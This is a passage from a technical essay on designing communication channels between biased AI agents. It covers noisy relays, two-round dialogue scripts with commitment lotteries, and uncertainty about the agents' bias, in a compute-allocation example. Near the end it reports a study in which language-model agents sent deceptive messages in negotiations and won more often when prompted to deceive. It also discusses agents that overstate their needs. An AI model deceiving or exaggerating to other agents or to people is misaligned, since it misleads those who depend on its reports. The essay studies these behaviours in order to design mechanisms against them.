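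A checksum can reveal which messages were replaced, even when it doesn't recover the originals. If genuine low messages carry a valid signature and replacements don't, the allocator can ignore the replacements. The agents are then back to plain cheap talk, which conveys no information at b = 1/4. The channel program should therefore sign every message it delivers, whether genuine or replaced, and the allocator should never see the project agent's own signature.

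Silence can also cause problems, because a workflow that expects a message may stop, report a timeout or ask for it again. Zhou and colleagues saw an immediate sign of trouble in every run that failed after a missing final handoff. The builder can avoid this by having the channel deliver something at a fixed time every round, even when there is no request.

### Replacing messages written in natural language

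Random characters make a poor replacement, because the allocator would know at once that the message was noise. A missing paragraph is harder to notice. Among the failed runs in which Zhou and colleagues had removed required evidence but left the message readable, 76% gave no immediate warning. When they altered the content instead, the figure was 26%. Changes that leave a message readable therefore often pass unnoticed, but not reliably enough for a channel in which the receiver must never be able to detect the noise.

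*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce a more convincing replacement message. Seven language models played a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if enough others cooperate too. For some agents, the simulator reversed the announced choice before the others saw it. It then called the same model again to write a one-sentence justification for the false choice. The next agent saw an ordinary message with no sign of the change.

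That method would need two changes to suit a strategic channel. Liu and colleagues always reversed the original choice, so the replacement still depended on it, but the noise here must be independent of what the sender wrote. They also kept the original confidence score, which would help the allocator spot replacements if agents with small needs tend to report lower confidence.

For project reports, a model could write the replacement from the project's public details and a randomly chosen low level of need, without seeing the original. The same model should also rewrite the genuine reports, since a difference in style could otherwise reveal which reports are replacements. Replacements and genuine reports also need to match in length and response time.

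However, such a report would make false statements about a real project, and a person or another agent might act on them. Fixed wording is safer if it is true whether the agent stayed silent or the channel discarded its request, as with "No priority request reached the allocator." The channel then withholds information but never adds false information. Fixed wording also removes the need for a writing model, so a builder should use free text only if the allocator needs it for some other purpose.

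### Noise that nobody planned

Accidental noise in the sender's observations doesn't bring the same benefit, and only leaves the sender with less to communicate. Suppose a fifth of the project agent's readings are worthless. The agent knows this but can't tell which ones, so it pulls every estimate towards the average, and its estimates now cover a range of 0.8 instead of 1. If its bias is still 0.2, that bias now acts like 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 because the range is narrower, and at 0.25 plain messages convey nothing. Noise helps when it comes between the sender's message and the receiver, because it changes how the receiver interprets the message.

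Errors also build up when agents pass messages along a chain. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, model a yes-or-no fact that may flip at each step. If the chance of a flip is μ in either direction, a message that has travelled t steps is correct with probability

(1 + (1 − 2μ)^t)/2.

If each step in a chain has a 5% chance of flipping a yes-or-no message, the message is correct 67% of the time after ten steps and 56% after twenty. A receiver that knows the error rates can still learn the truth by combining enough independent chains, though the number it needs grows exponentially with their length.

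The result changes completely if the receiver is even slightly unsure of the error rates. Jackson and colleagues prove that, as the chains get longer, such a receiver learns nothing in the limit, however many sources it has. Suppose "yes" turns into "no" at a somewhat different rate from the reverse. After many steps, the share of "yes" messages depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two rates, so a receiver that is unsure of the ratio can't tell whether a majority of "yes" messages reflects the facts or the errors. This is a good reason for a builder to add the noise in a single step and measure it, rather than rely on errors in a long chain.

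The effect of noise also depends on whether several receivers get the same error. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people estimated a room's temperature in groups of four over 25 rounds. Everyone saw the other members' earlier estimates and an accurate thermometer that they had been told might be unreliable. In one condition, the system altered the estimates separately for each person who saw them. In another, it altered estimates before storing them, so several people could see the same error. Groups with shared errors spent 22% of rounds clustered around a wrong temperature, compared with 10% for groups with separate errors and 16% for groups with no added noise.

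Salahshour and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, two old models. Noise lowered the confidence of both. GPT-3.5-turbo also became less accurate, while GPT-4o-mini stayed almost perfect. Neither consistently showed the human pattern, in which shared errors did more harm. The models could read the correct temperature directly, so they had little need for the messages.

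With a strategic channel and b = 1/4, the allocator should raise its grant from 1/12 to 1/4 after a low message but keep trusting a high message completely. Lowering its confidence in every message isn't quite the right response, because it would then grant too little after a genuine request.

Deliberate noise also reverses the lesson about shared errors, so the channel should draw once and give every allocator the same result. If two allocators received separate draws and compared them, both would miss a genuine request only 1% of the time, which would remove most of the noise.

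### Testing the channel

No published study seems to have tested deliberate noise on language-model agents with conflicting goals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested models as biased senders, but without adding noise to their messages. The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Salahshour and colleagues used noisy channels, but their agents had no reason to exaggerate, so the results can't show whether noise reduces exaggeration. The case for using noise on AI agents therefore rests on theory. A first experiment at b = 1/4 could be small, since the earlier estimate of about 200 episodes per arm also applies here.

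Before running it, the builder should confirm that the noise reaches the allocator. Zhou and colleagues did this by comparing each original message with what the receiving agent got. In their main experiment, 318 of the 16,200 scheduled faults never took effect because the run ended first. For the priority-request channel, the builder can send 1,000 test requests through the complete system, including its retry code and logging, and count how many the allocator receives. The count should be close to 900. If it is close to 990, something is probably resending the missing requests once.

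The builder next tests whether the allocator can recognise the noise. The builder collects 200 rounds in which the agent stayed silent and 200 in which the channel discarded a request, shows the allocator everything it would normally see, and asks it which rounds are which. The allocator should be right about half the time. A score above 55% suggests a leak, perhaps through timing or a log entry.

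Finally, the builder checks that the allocator accounts for the noise. The builder tells it that only projects needing at least 1/6 send requests, and that the channel discards 0% of them in one case, 10% in another and 30% in a third. When no request arrives, the right grants are 0.08, 0.25 and 0.38 respectively. An allocator that grants about 0.08 in all three cases is assuming that a project with no request must have a small need, and strategic project agents would learn to send a request every time.

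## Requiring several rounds of dialogue

In a structured dialogue, the two agents talk directly, with no relay or added noise. When the sender is strategic, follow-up questions alone do not help the allocator learn more.

### Why more questions are not enough

Suppose the allocator first asks whether a project needs more than half the pool, then asks about a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. A project agent that knows the questions can work out which grant each sequence of answers leads to, then give the answers that lead to the grant it likes best. Choosing a sequence of answers is then the same as choosing one long message, so the limits on plain messages still apply, and at b = 1/4 the allocator learns nothing even from twenty questions.

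The allocator has no private information to contribute, but it can help make the conversation unpredictable. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) explains that claiming a large need is risky when an agent can't foresee whether it will get a chance to say more. Because losses grow with the square of the error, the risk is greatest for agents with the smallest needs, and they admit those needs to avoid it.

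The gamble works only if neither side controls the result. A project agent that could choose the result would face no risk, and an allocator that could choose it would always ask for more information.

### A two-round script

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, extended the cheap talk model to conversations with several stages. Their script for small biases doesn't work at b = 1/4, so this example uses b = 1/10:

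1. The project agent says whether the project needs more than 0.2 of the pool. If it doesn't, the allocator grants 0.1.
2. If it does, the two agents draw a lottery. With probability 4/9, talk ends and the allocator grants 0.6.
3. Otherwise, the project agent says whether the need is above 0.4. The allocator grants 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't.

The agents can draw the lottery during the first round or just after it, as long as the project agent gives its first answer before it knows the result.

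Each grant is the midpoint of the range the allocator has learned, so the allocator has no reason to choose a different amount. The project agent's incentives depend on two boundaries.

At the second boundary, an agent whose project needs 0.4 wants 0.5. The two possible grants, 0.3 and 0.7, are both 0.2 away, so the agent is indifferent between them. Agents with smaller needs prefer 0.3, and those with larger needs prefer 0.7.

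At the first boundary, an agent whose project needs 0.2 wants 0.3. If it says "not above 0.2", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.2² = 0.04. If it says "above 0.2", it gets 0.6 with probability 4/9 and its ideal grant of 0.3 otherwise. Its expected loss is

4/9 × 0.3² + 5/9 × 0 = 0.04,

so it is indifferent here too.

Without the risk of an early end, this agent would always say "above 0.2" and get exactly what it wants. If the grants stayed the same, every agent with a need above 0.1 would also say "above 0.2". The bottom message would then unravel, because three credible messages are possible only when the bias is below 1/12.

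Projects below 0.2 contribute 0.2³/12, or 0.0007, to the allocator's loss. Projects above 0.2 contribute 0.8³/12 = 0.0427 if talk ends early and (0.2³ + 0.6³)/12 = 0.0187 if it continues. Weighting these last two figures by 4/9 and 5/9 and adding the first gives a total loss of 0.030. This equals the b(1 − b)/3 limit, so no relay could do better. The best plain messages give a loss of 0.031.

For any bias between 1/18 and 1/8, the first boundary is 2b, the second is 1/2 − b, and talk should end with probability

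(18b − 1)(1 − 2b)/(3(1 + 2b)(1 − 6b)).

This probability is 0 at 1/18 and 1 at 1/8, the two biases where plain messages already reach the limit. Smaller biases need more boundaries. In the general pattern given by Goltsman and colleagues, the lower boundaries fall at 2b, 8b, 18b and so on.

The ending probability doesn't have to be exact. At b = 1/10, any value between 0.3 and 0.6 keeps more than three quarters of the gain, provided that both agents know the value and adjust to it.

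### A lottery that neither side can bias

In a simple joint lottery that Wolitzky describes, two players each name a number from 0 to 99 at the same time, add the numbers and keep the last two digits. If one player picks at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the idea to research on repeated games that the US disarmament agency commissioned in the 1960s.

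Each agent can name a number from 0 to 8. They add the numbers, subtract 9 if the total is 9 or more, and end the talk if the result is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives a 4/9 chance of ending.

Programs can't rely on sending their numbers at exactly the same moment, and whichever number arrives second could be chosen to fit the first. A commitment solves this:

1. Each program draws its number and a long random string. It computes a hash of the two together with its own name, and sends only the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that nobody can feasibly reverse or match with different data.
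2. Once both hashes have arrived, each program reveals its number and its string.
3. Each program recomputes the other's hash to check that the number hasn't changed, and then both add the numbers.

Without the random string, a program could hash all nine possible numbers and see which one matched. Including the name stops one program from copying the other's hash and then copying its revealed number.

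Ordinary code should draw the numbers because language models favour certain ones, as described earlier. If both models always picked 7, the result would always be 5 and the dialogue would never end early.

If one organisation runs both agents, its code can draw the lottery and announce the result. That code never receives the project agent's report, and both agents are supposed to know the result, so the code handles less secret information than a relay does. Commitments are for agents whose owners don't trust a common program.

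### What happens if one side refuses to reveal

The program that reveals second can work out the result before it reveals. It can then withhold its reveal if the result is unfavorable, so the script has to state in advance how to treat a missing reveal.

Drawing again after a refusal is a poor solution because an agent that wanted the dialogue to continue would refuse whenever the result was to stop. A single redraw would cut the chance of an early end from 4/9 to 16/81, or about 20%. If the allocator's grants stayed the same, every agent with a need above 0.157 would then claim to need more than 0.2.

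Ending the talk after a refusal works if the allocator refuses. Once it has heard "above 0.2", its expected squared error is 0.053 if talk ends and 0.023 if it continues, so it never gains by forcing an end. But some project agents would gain. An agent whose project needs between 0.35 and 0.55 would prefer the 0.6 it gets if talk ends to the grant it would get in the second round, so it would withhold its number.

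A simpler version of the lottery avoids this. Only the allocator commits to a number. The project agent then openly sends its first answer and its own number together, which leaves it nothing to withhold. The allocator then reveals its number, which it has no reason to refuse to do. If the project agent sends no answer in either round, the allocator treats this as the lower answer, which the agent could have given anyway.

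The end of the talk also has to be final. After an early end, the allocator still has an incentive to ask its second question, and many project agents have an incentive to answer it. In theory, both sides ignore any further messages because they expect them to be meaningless. In software, the builder should close the channel and treat a new request for the same job as part of the old conversation, because reopening the talk once would have the same effect as one redraw.

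### Why the script stops working at 1/8

The 1/8 limit for finite dialogue exists because an optimal protocol must always give a sender in state 0 its ideal action, b. Goltsman and colleagues show that in a finite dialogue, the receiver must then take action b in every state up to some boundary and in no state above it. The receiver's action is the average of the states up to that boundary, so the boundary must be 2b.

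A sender just below that boundary wants almost 3b but gets b, so it misses its ideal by 2b. If it pretends to be above the boundary, it gets at least 2b and at most 1/2 + b, the average state above the boundary. It will stay honest only if 1/2 + b is at least as far from its ideal as b is:

1/2 − 2b ≥ 2b, and so b ≤ 1/8.

At b = 1/4, the allocator would have to grant 0.25 to every project that needs less than 0.5. An agent whose project needs 0.49 wants 0.74, so it would lie and claim slightly more, which would get it between 0.5 and 0.75.

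The relay escapes this problem because its noise raises the average need behind a low recommendation without including every project up to 0.5.

The two-round script therefore matches the relay only where plain messages already work well. Its largest benefit is at b = 1/12, where it lowers the loss by about 8%, from 0.0278 to 0.0255. At b = 1/10 it lowers the loss by less than 3%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the gain would take about 3,100 episodes per arm at b = 1/12 and about 30,000 at b = 1/10.

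### A different script for larger biases

Krishna and Morgan found a second kind of equilibrium that works for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.354. Its first question separates the middle of the range from the two ends. At b = 1/4, the best version runs roughly as follows:

1. The project agent says whether the need is between 0.08 and 0.97. If it is, talk ends and the allocator grants 0.52.
2. If it isn't, the agents draw a lottery. With probability 0.56, talk ends and the allocator grants 0.31.
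3. Otherwise, the project agent says which end the need is at. The allocator grants 0.04 for the low end and 0.98 for the high end.

An agent with a tiny need benefits from being grouped with a few agents that have enormous needs. If the dialogue ends early, the allocator can't tell them apart and grants 0.31, which is close to the roughly 0.25 that the agent with the tiny need wants. An agent with an enormous need accepts the risk of getting 0.31 because it may get 0.98.

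The loss is about 0.070, compared with 0.083 for plain messages and 0.0625 for the best relay, so this script achieves roughly two thirds of the relay's gain. Detecting the difference from plain messages would take about 500 episodes per arm. However, more than half the time, a project that needs the entire pool gets less than a third of it. Only about 3% of projects need that much or close to it, but a builder might still find this unacceptable.

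| Bias b | Plain messages | Best known two-round script | Best relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | None known | 0.080 |

### Longer and unlimited conversations

In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) studied whether more rounds help, using dialogues in which one of the sender's two possible messages and one of the lottery's two possible results end the talk at every stage. They found that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, allowing one more round always improves the best dialogue of this kind, however many rounds it already has. Above 1/√8, no finite dialogue of this kind conveys any information.

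The improvement from an extra round can be too small for a builder to notice. At b = 1/4, a third round lowers the loss by only about 0.00002. Chen and colleagues also found no sudden improvement when the number of rounds becomes infinite.

Other dialogues might do better. Chen and colleagues describe some that don't fit their pattern, including one in which the sender's first message groups alternating intervals. They conjecture that with two rounds, none of these beats Krishna and Morgan's script. According to Wolitzky, nobody knew as of 2024 which dialogue is best above 1/8, or whether any dialogue can convey information above 1/√8.

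In other games, longer talk can matter much more. Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message even when only one side has private information, and characterised every outcome such talk can reach. Any of these conversations can be put in a standard form where the informed player's messages alternate with joint lotteries. The result covers games with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't formally apply to the compute example.

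Forges describes her 1990 example, in which a job candidate knows which kinds of task suit them and an employer has to assign one. The candidate does much better, whatever their tastes, if the conversation has no fixed deadline. The conversation always ends eventually, but no limit set in advance would be long enough to get the full benefit. A cap on the number of rounds, which most agent software has, would rule out this kind of equilibrium.

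Extra rounds help less when the sender wants the same thing whatever the facts are, as when a project agent always wants the whole pool. Forges reports a 2019 result by Lipnowski and Ravid that in such games, extra rounds do not raise the sender's best expected payoff, although they can help the receiver.

### What extra rounds do to language models

The theory assumes that a message affects an agent only through the information it carries. Language models also react to text that carries none.

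In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents play simple games for ten rounds. The agents ran on four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players' interests conflict, to one where their interests coincide. In half the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move.

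Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Two models, Qwen and Granite, account for most of the drop, because without messages they switched moves in more than 90% of rounds. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. They significantly increased it in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation.

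Lorè and colleagues then replaced the partner's latest message with irrelevant text and calculated the model's expected switching rate. In Qwen, the irrelevant text reduced expected switching by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the real message. In Falcon, it had about the same effect as the real message. But labelling the same irrelevant text as coming from the partner raised expected switching in all four models, by 0.5 to 10.9 points.

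The effect of a message also depended on the partner's previous move. In Gemma, replacing a message about mutual benefit with a selfish one made switching more likely after one type of move and less likely after the other. An allocator's interpretation of "above 0.2" might likewise depend on how its last exchange with the project agent went.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, found a similar effect using only the Prisoner's Dilemma. It measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth trend over ten rounds. For Qwen in a business framing, one-sentence messages reduced this deviation from 0.41 to less than 0.01. Cooperation became steadier in most combinations of model and framing, but Falcon's became slightly, though not significantly, less steady in the social and team framings.

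Both studies measured whether agents behaved consistently. Their agents had no private facts to report, so the results can't show whether more rounds make reports more accurate. They do show that a two-round script could change an allocator's grants just by adding text to its context.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses games that are closer to a real exchange between self-interested agents. Four players with secret objectives compete for territory and can hold private, non-binding talks of up to eight messages. Judging by their private reasoning, the models sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of these talks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, the figure was 31.2%.

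The chance to reply didn't stop the deception. The models may not have used that chance well, since they accepted 67.6% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for human players. Deception also seems to have helped agents win. When O'Neill and colleagues prompted agents to deceive when necessary, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. The study didn't compare one message with several, so it doesn't show whether questioning makes a biased agent more accurate. Testing this on the compute example would require keeping the project agent and the states the same while allowing one, two or eight messages.

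Until someone runs such a test, the audit described earlier is a better guide than the number of rounds. If an agent reports its need plus 0.1, forcing it to answer only "above" or "not above" would raise the loss from almost zero to 0.030.

### Checking that the agents follow the script

The builder can begin by running the script at b = 1/10 on 900 known states spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both agents follow it, the results should be close to these:

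| How the talk ends | Episodes | Average need, and correct grant |
|---|---|---|
| "Not above 0.2" | 180 | 0.1 |
| The lottery ends it | 320 | 0.6 |
| "Not above 0.4" | 100 | 0.3 |
| "Above 0.4" | 300 | 0.7 |

If the lottery is fair, there is a 95% chance that it ends between about 294 and 346 of the 720 talks that reach it. The share of talks that end early should also be the same for projects that need 0.3 and those that need 0.9. A difference would suggest that one side is refusing to reveal or has found a way to predict the result.

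Correct answers don't show that the project agent understands the gamble, since an honest agent would give the same ones. To test this, the builder can change the odds that talk continues and tell the agent, while keeping the grants the same. A strategic agent should say "above 0.2" whenever the need is above 0.1 if talk always continues, but only when the need is above 0.25 if talk always ends. If the agent keeps its boundary at 0.2 in both cases, it is simply answering the question, and the builder can drop the script and ask it for the exact number.

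The allocator needs a separate test with prepared transcripts. If a transcript ends early, after the answer "above 0.2", the allocator should grant 0.6. It should still grant 0.6 when the builder adds a neutral sentence about as long as a second answer, such as a note that the request has been logged. If the grant changes, the allocator is reacting to the extra text, and part of any gain from the second round may come from that reaction rather than from what the project agent said.

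## When the bias or the sender has been misjudged

The noise level, the relay's cutoff and the odds of the dialogue's lottery all depend on the bias b, and the builder has only an estimate of it. The builder may also be wrong about whether the project agent is strategic at all. For example, suppose the priority-request channel designed for b = 1/4 keeps discarding 10% of requests when the bias or the agent differs from what the builder assumed.

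### The 10% channel at other biases

Assume first that both agents are strategic and know the true bias, so they readjust to it. If the project agent's cutoff is t, the earlier formulas give the allocator's best grants:

after silence: g₀ = (0.45t² + 0.05)/(0.9t + 0.1)

after a request: g₁ = (1 + t)/2.

As before, the cutoff satisfies t + b = (g₀ + g₁)/2.

If the true bias is 0.35, this gives a cutoff of 0.075 and grants of 0.313 and 0.538. The allocator receives no message in 16.8% of cases, so the variance of its grants is 0.168 × 0.832 × 0.2246², or 0.0070. Subtracting that from 1/12 leaves a loss of 0.0763. The best possible loss at this bias is 0.0758, so the error in the estimate raises the loss by only about 0.0005.

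If the true bias is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.372 and the grants are 0.258 and 0.686. The allocator receives nothing in 43.5% of cases, the variance is 0.0450 and the loss is 0.0383. Without noise, the loss would be 0.0308.

| True bias | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0344 | 0.0383 | 0.0300 |
| 0.15 | 0.0433 | 0.0431 | 0.0455 | 0.0425 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0534 | 0.0539 | 0.0533 |
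| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0637 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.35 | 0.0833 | 0.0778 | 0.0763 | 0.0758 |

Noise can't make plain messages worse when the bias is above 1/4, because they already convey nothing, but below that it damages messages that worked. At a bias of 0.1, noise does make the agent more candid. The cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.372, which splits the range more evenly and brings a gain of about 0.006, but the lost requests cause a loss of about 0.013. With 10% noise, the gain and loss are equal at a bias of about 0.164.

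Some of the damage at 0.1 comes from the code rather than the noise. Suppose agents with needs below 0.067 sent their own message, those with needs above 0.4 sent requests, and only the middle group stayed silent. The loss would then be 0.033, even if the channel discarded a tenth of each kind of message.

A relay built for b = 1/4 gives the same figures as the 10% channel, because it uses only which side of its cutoff a report falls on. The results are worse if only the project agent adjusts. An allocator that keeps granting 1/4 and 7/12 then has a loss of 0.081 when the true bias is 0.35 and 0.047 when it is 0.1.

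The two-round dialogue tolerates less error in the estimated bias, because its advantage over plain messages is so small. If the script is designed for b = 0.1 but the true bias is 0.05, the loss is 0.019, compared with 0.016 for plain messages. If the true bias is 0.15, the loss is 0.046, compared with 0.043.

### A sender that is franker than expected

Suppose the project agent isn't strategic and always reports its need plus 0.25, as the audited models tended to do. The allocator subtracts 0.25 and, without noise, makes no error.

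Then the builder adds a channel that replaces 10% of the reports with random numbers from the same range. After subtracting the offset, the allocator has a number r that is right nine times in ten and otherwise unrelated to the project. Its best grant is 0.9r + 0.05, and its loss is

(1 − 0.9²)/12 = 0.0158.

Noise has raised the loss from zero to about 0.016 and bought nothing in return, because this agent had no exaggeration left to discourage.

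If the allocator could tell which reports were random, it would grant 1/2 only in those cases, and the loss would be 0.1/12, or 0.0083. Blume and colleagues show that two agents with identical goals can arrange this by using only a tiny part of the message space, so that a random replacement almost never looks genuine. The agents must coordinate on this, because if the sender simply states its need, the allocator pulls every number towards the average, which gives the sender a reason to overstate.

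The message format can do more harm than the noise. An honest agent on the priority-request channel reports only whether its need is above 1/6, so the allocator's loss is 0.0625 instead of zero. The loss can be larger with a relay. An agent that adds 0.25 to every report never reports less than 0.25, which is above the relay's cutoff of 1/6, so the relay's recommendations carry no information. The loss is then 0.083 if the allocator notices and 0.096 if it keeps following the recommendations.

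So noise does the most harm when the agents are closer in their goals, or franker, than the builder assumed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people, like language models, often told the receiver more than the best equilibrium allows.

### When only the sender knows its bias

The allocator may deal with many project agents and not know which are biased. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied this problem for investors who are unsure whether a financial analyst's incentives match their own. They found that any such doubt rules out full revelation, even by an analyst whose incentives do match. Under certain conditions, an aligned analyst can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

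The receiver can believe a report that a biased sender would have no reason to make. An analyst paid to promote a stock wouldn't want to rate it poorly, so investors can believe a poor rating, but a glowing one could come from either a paid or an unbiased analyst. Similarly, an unbiased project agent can convince the allocator that it needs little, but when it needs a lot, the allocator can't tell it from a biased agent.

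Telling the allocator each agent's bias would correct the misjudgment, but *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Madarasz and Li, 2008) found that disclosure leaves both sides worse off in many cases. Hiding the bias lets the more biased expert communicate more precisely.

For example, an agent sending plain messages might be equally likely to have a bias of 1/8 or 1/4. If the allocator knows the bias, an agent with bias 1/8 can say "low" or "high", which gives a loss of 0.0365, and an agent with bias 1/4 conveys nothing, which gives a loss of 0.0833. The average loss is 0.0599.

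If the bias is secret, there is an equilibrium in which both types use both words. The less biased agent says "low" when its need is below 0.20, and the more biased agent does so when its need is below 0.07. The allocator grants 0.083 after "low" and 0.566 after "high". The more biased agent is willing to admit a tiny need because the allocator can't distinguish it from less biased agents with somewhat larger needs, and so grants more. The average loss falls to 0.0557.

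With biases of 0.1 and 0.4, keeping the bias secret raises the loss from 0.0571 to 0.0639. Even when its project needs nothing, the more biased agent wants 0.4, which is nearer to the high grant than to the low one, so it always says "high". Hiding which agent is speaking doesn't make this agent more credible, and it makes the other agent's "high" less informative. Secrecy helps only if the more biased agent's bias is close enough to the other's that it also sends informative messages.

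Disclosing a sender's bias can also do harm when the sender sometimes has nothing to report. In the model in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), a decision maker who knows that an expert leans upward takes silence as a sign of bad news. This inference is wrong when the expert is silent out of ignorance, and it makes disclosure harmful when the bias is small. For example, a project agent whose usage monitor had failed would have nothing to report, and an allocator that knew of its bias would cut its grant for no good reason.

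A fixed action rule handles a secret bias much more simply. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, proved that with squared losses and a bias independent of the state, the builder does best by setting the same cap for every agent, whatever the distribution of biases. Offering a menu of rules, so that agents with different biases reveal themselves by what they pick, does not improve the result.

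The best cap c satisfies (1 − c)² = the average of b², where b is the bias. For biases of 0.1 and 0.4, the best cap is 0.708, with a loss of 0.047. A builder who used the average bias of 0.25 would set the cap at 0.75, and the loss would be barely higher.

### When nobody knows the bias yet

Sometimes the project agent doesn't know its own bias either, because it depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a client is equally likely to bring a project's deadline forward or leave it unchanged. The project agent will want 0.4 more than the allocator thinks right if the deadline is brought forward, and 0.1 more if it isn't. The deadline doesn't affect what the allocator wants. The builder could ask the client and tell both agents the answer before they talk.

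Jain and Roy show that until the agents learn the answer, they behave as if the bias were its average, here 0.25. Whether to find out therefore depends on the channel:

| Channel | Loss if both agents learn the bias | Loss if neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain messages | 0.057 | 0.083 |
| Best relay | 0.055 | 0.0625 |
| Fixed action rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |

With an optimal relay, revealing the bias never raises the average loss. The relay's loss, b(1 − b)/3, rises steeply at first and then levels off. The loss is 0.03 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.4, so the average is 0.055, which is below the loss of 0.0625 at 0.25. This requires the relay to switch to the rule for whichever bias the client's answer implies.

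With plain messages, the loss doesn't follow a smooth curve as the bias grows, because the agents lose messages one at a time. Full disclosure is best in the deadline example, but a vaguer study of demand is better in Jain and Roy's example of a regional manager advising headquarters, where the bias is 0.0249 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong. Full disclosure lets the manager use five messages after weak-demand news and none after strong-demand news. The best study blurs the forecast so that the expected bias is either 0.027 or 0.146, which allows four messages or two. The total loss is then 0.0243, compared with 0.0259 under full disclosure and 0.0273 with no study, even though headquarters has a poorer forecast of demand than under full disclosure.

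Headquarters can avoid that last problem by keeping the detailed forecast to itself and publishing only the vague one. The manager's messages depend on the conflict both sides expect, not on what headquarters privately knows. But headquarters must commit to the format of the published report before it sees the data.

Jain and Roy found that a partly revealing report was best in about 38% of a wide grid of cases. The more elaborate designs reduced the loss by about 10% at most, and all of them assume that the agents use as many messages as they credibly can. For most builders, telling both agents about the deadline is good enough.

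### Why an agent's bias is hard to pin down

A project agent's bias comes from its prompt, its training and its current task. A new model version, a rewritten instruction or an approaching deadline can change that bias without notice.

The bias may also not be a constant shift. If the agent wants one and a half times what the allocator would grant, its average bias is still 0.25, as in the running example, but it wants nothing extra for a project that needs nothing. Plain messages now work. If the agent says "low" below a cutoff of 0.25 and "high" above it, the allocator grants 0.125 or 0.625. An agent at the cutoff wants 0.375, halfway between the two grants. The loss is 0.036, far below the 0.0625 that the best relay achieves with a constant bias of 1/4. Adding 10% noise raises the loss to 0.045, so a builder who had measured only the average bias would have added noise that the channel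 didn't need.

There is only indirect evidence on how stable models' preferences are. Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, but every prompt stated the bias, so their audit tested how models report a preference they are given, not whether the preference itself is stable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* reports inconsistent valuations, which are closer to direct evidence. A builder needs to know how one agent's preferred action compares with another's across prompts, tasks and versions, and neither study made that comparison.

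The builder can collect that data by repeating the earlier comparison of the two agents' preferred grants for every prompt in use and after each model update. The gap matters most for the smallest projects, because the sender in state 0 determines how much any protocol can achieve.

### Designing without a single estimate

If the estimates still disagree, the builder can plan for the largest plausible bias. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed action rules for a designer who doesn't know which states are likely and wants to minimize the loss in the worst state.

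Without randomisation, the best guarantee for a bias b of up to 1/2 is b², or 0.0625 at b = 1/4. The designer gets it by letting the agent choose any action between 0 and 1. The earlier cap of 0.75 gives the same guarantee at b = 1/4, because with that cap no grant can miss the project's need by more than 0.25 in either direction. This holds for any bias between 0 and 1/4, even one that changes from project to project.

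Randomising can reduce the worst-case loss. At b = 1/2, one simple rule cuts it from 0.25 to 0.1875 by fixing the grant at 1/4 a third of the time and otherwise letting the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed grant does well when needs are small, and the agent's choice does well when they are large. The optimal rule has a default grant that is always available, a gap just above it, and sometimes a further range of grants with random limits. He and colleagues prove that this rule stays optimal when the designer knows only an upper limit on the bias. At b = 1/4, however, it lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.0625 to 0.0594, so a builder may as well use the plain cap.

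When the allocator is free to choose, planning for the largest bias is a mistake, because it means adding more noise, which is harmful when the bias is small. If the bias could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.35, 5% noise is better than 10%. At the biases in the table above, the loss with 5% noise is never more than 0.0045 worse than the best possible, while the loss with 10% noise is 0.0083 worse at a bias of 0.1.

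A designer can get round this problem when one agent handles many decisions. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, looked for rules that protect a decision maker against the worst preferences such an agent could have. The best rules can be as simple as a ranking, a quota or a budget, and they lead every type of agent to behave as if it shared the decision maker's goals.

The algebra is short when the bias is constant. The agent's total loss over its jobs is

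Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ − b)² = Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2bΣaᵢ + terms that don't depend on the grants.

If the total Σaᵢ is fixed, the bias drops out, and the agent wants the same division as the allocator.

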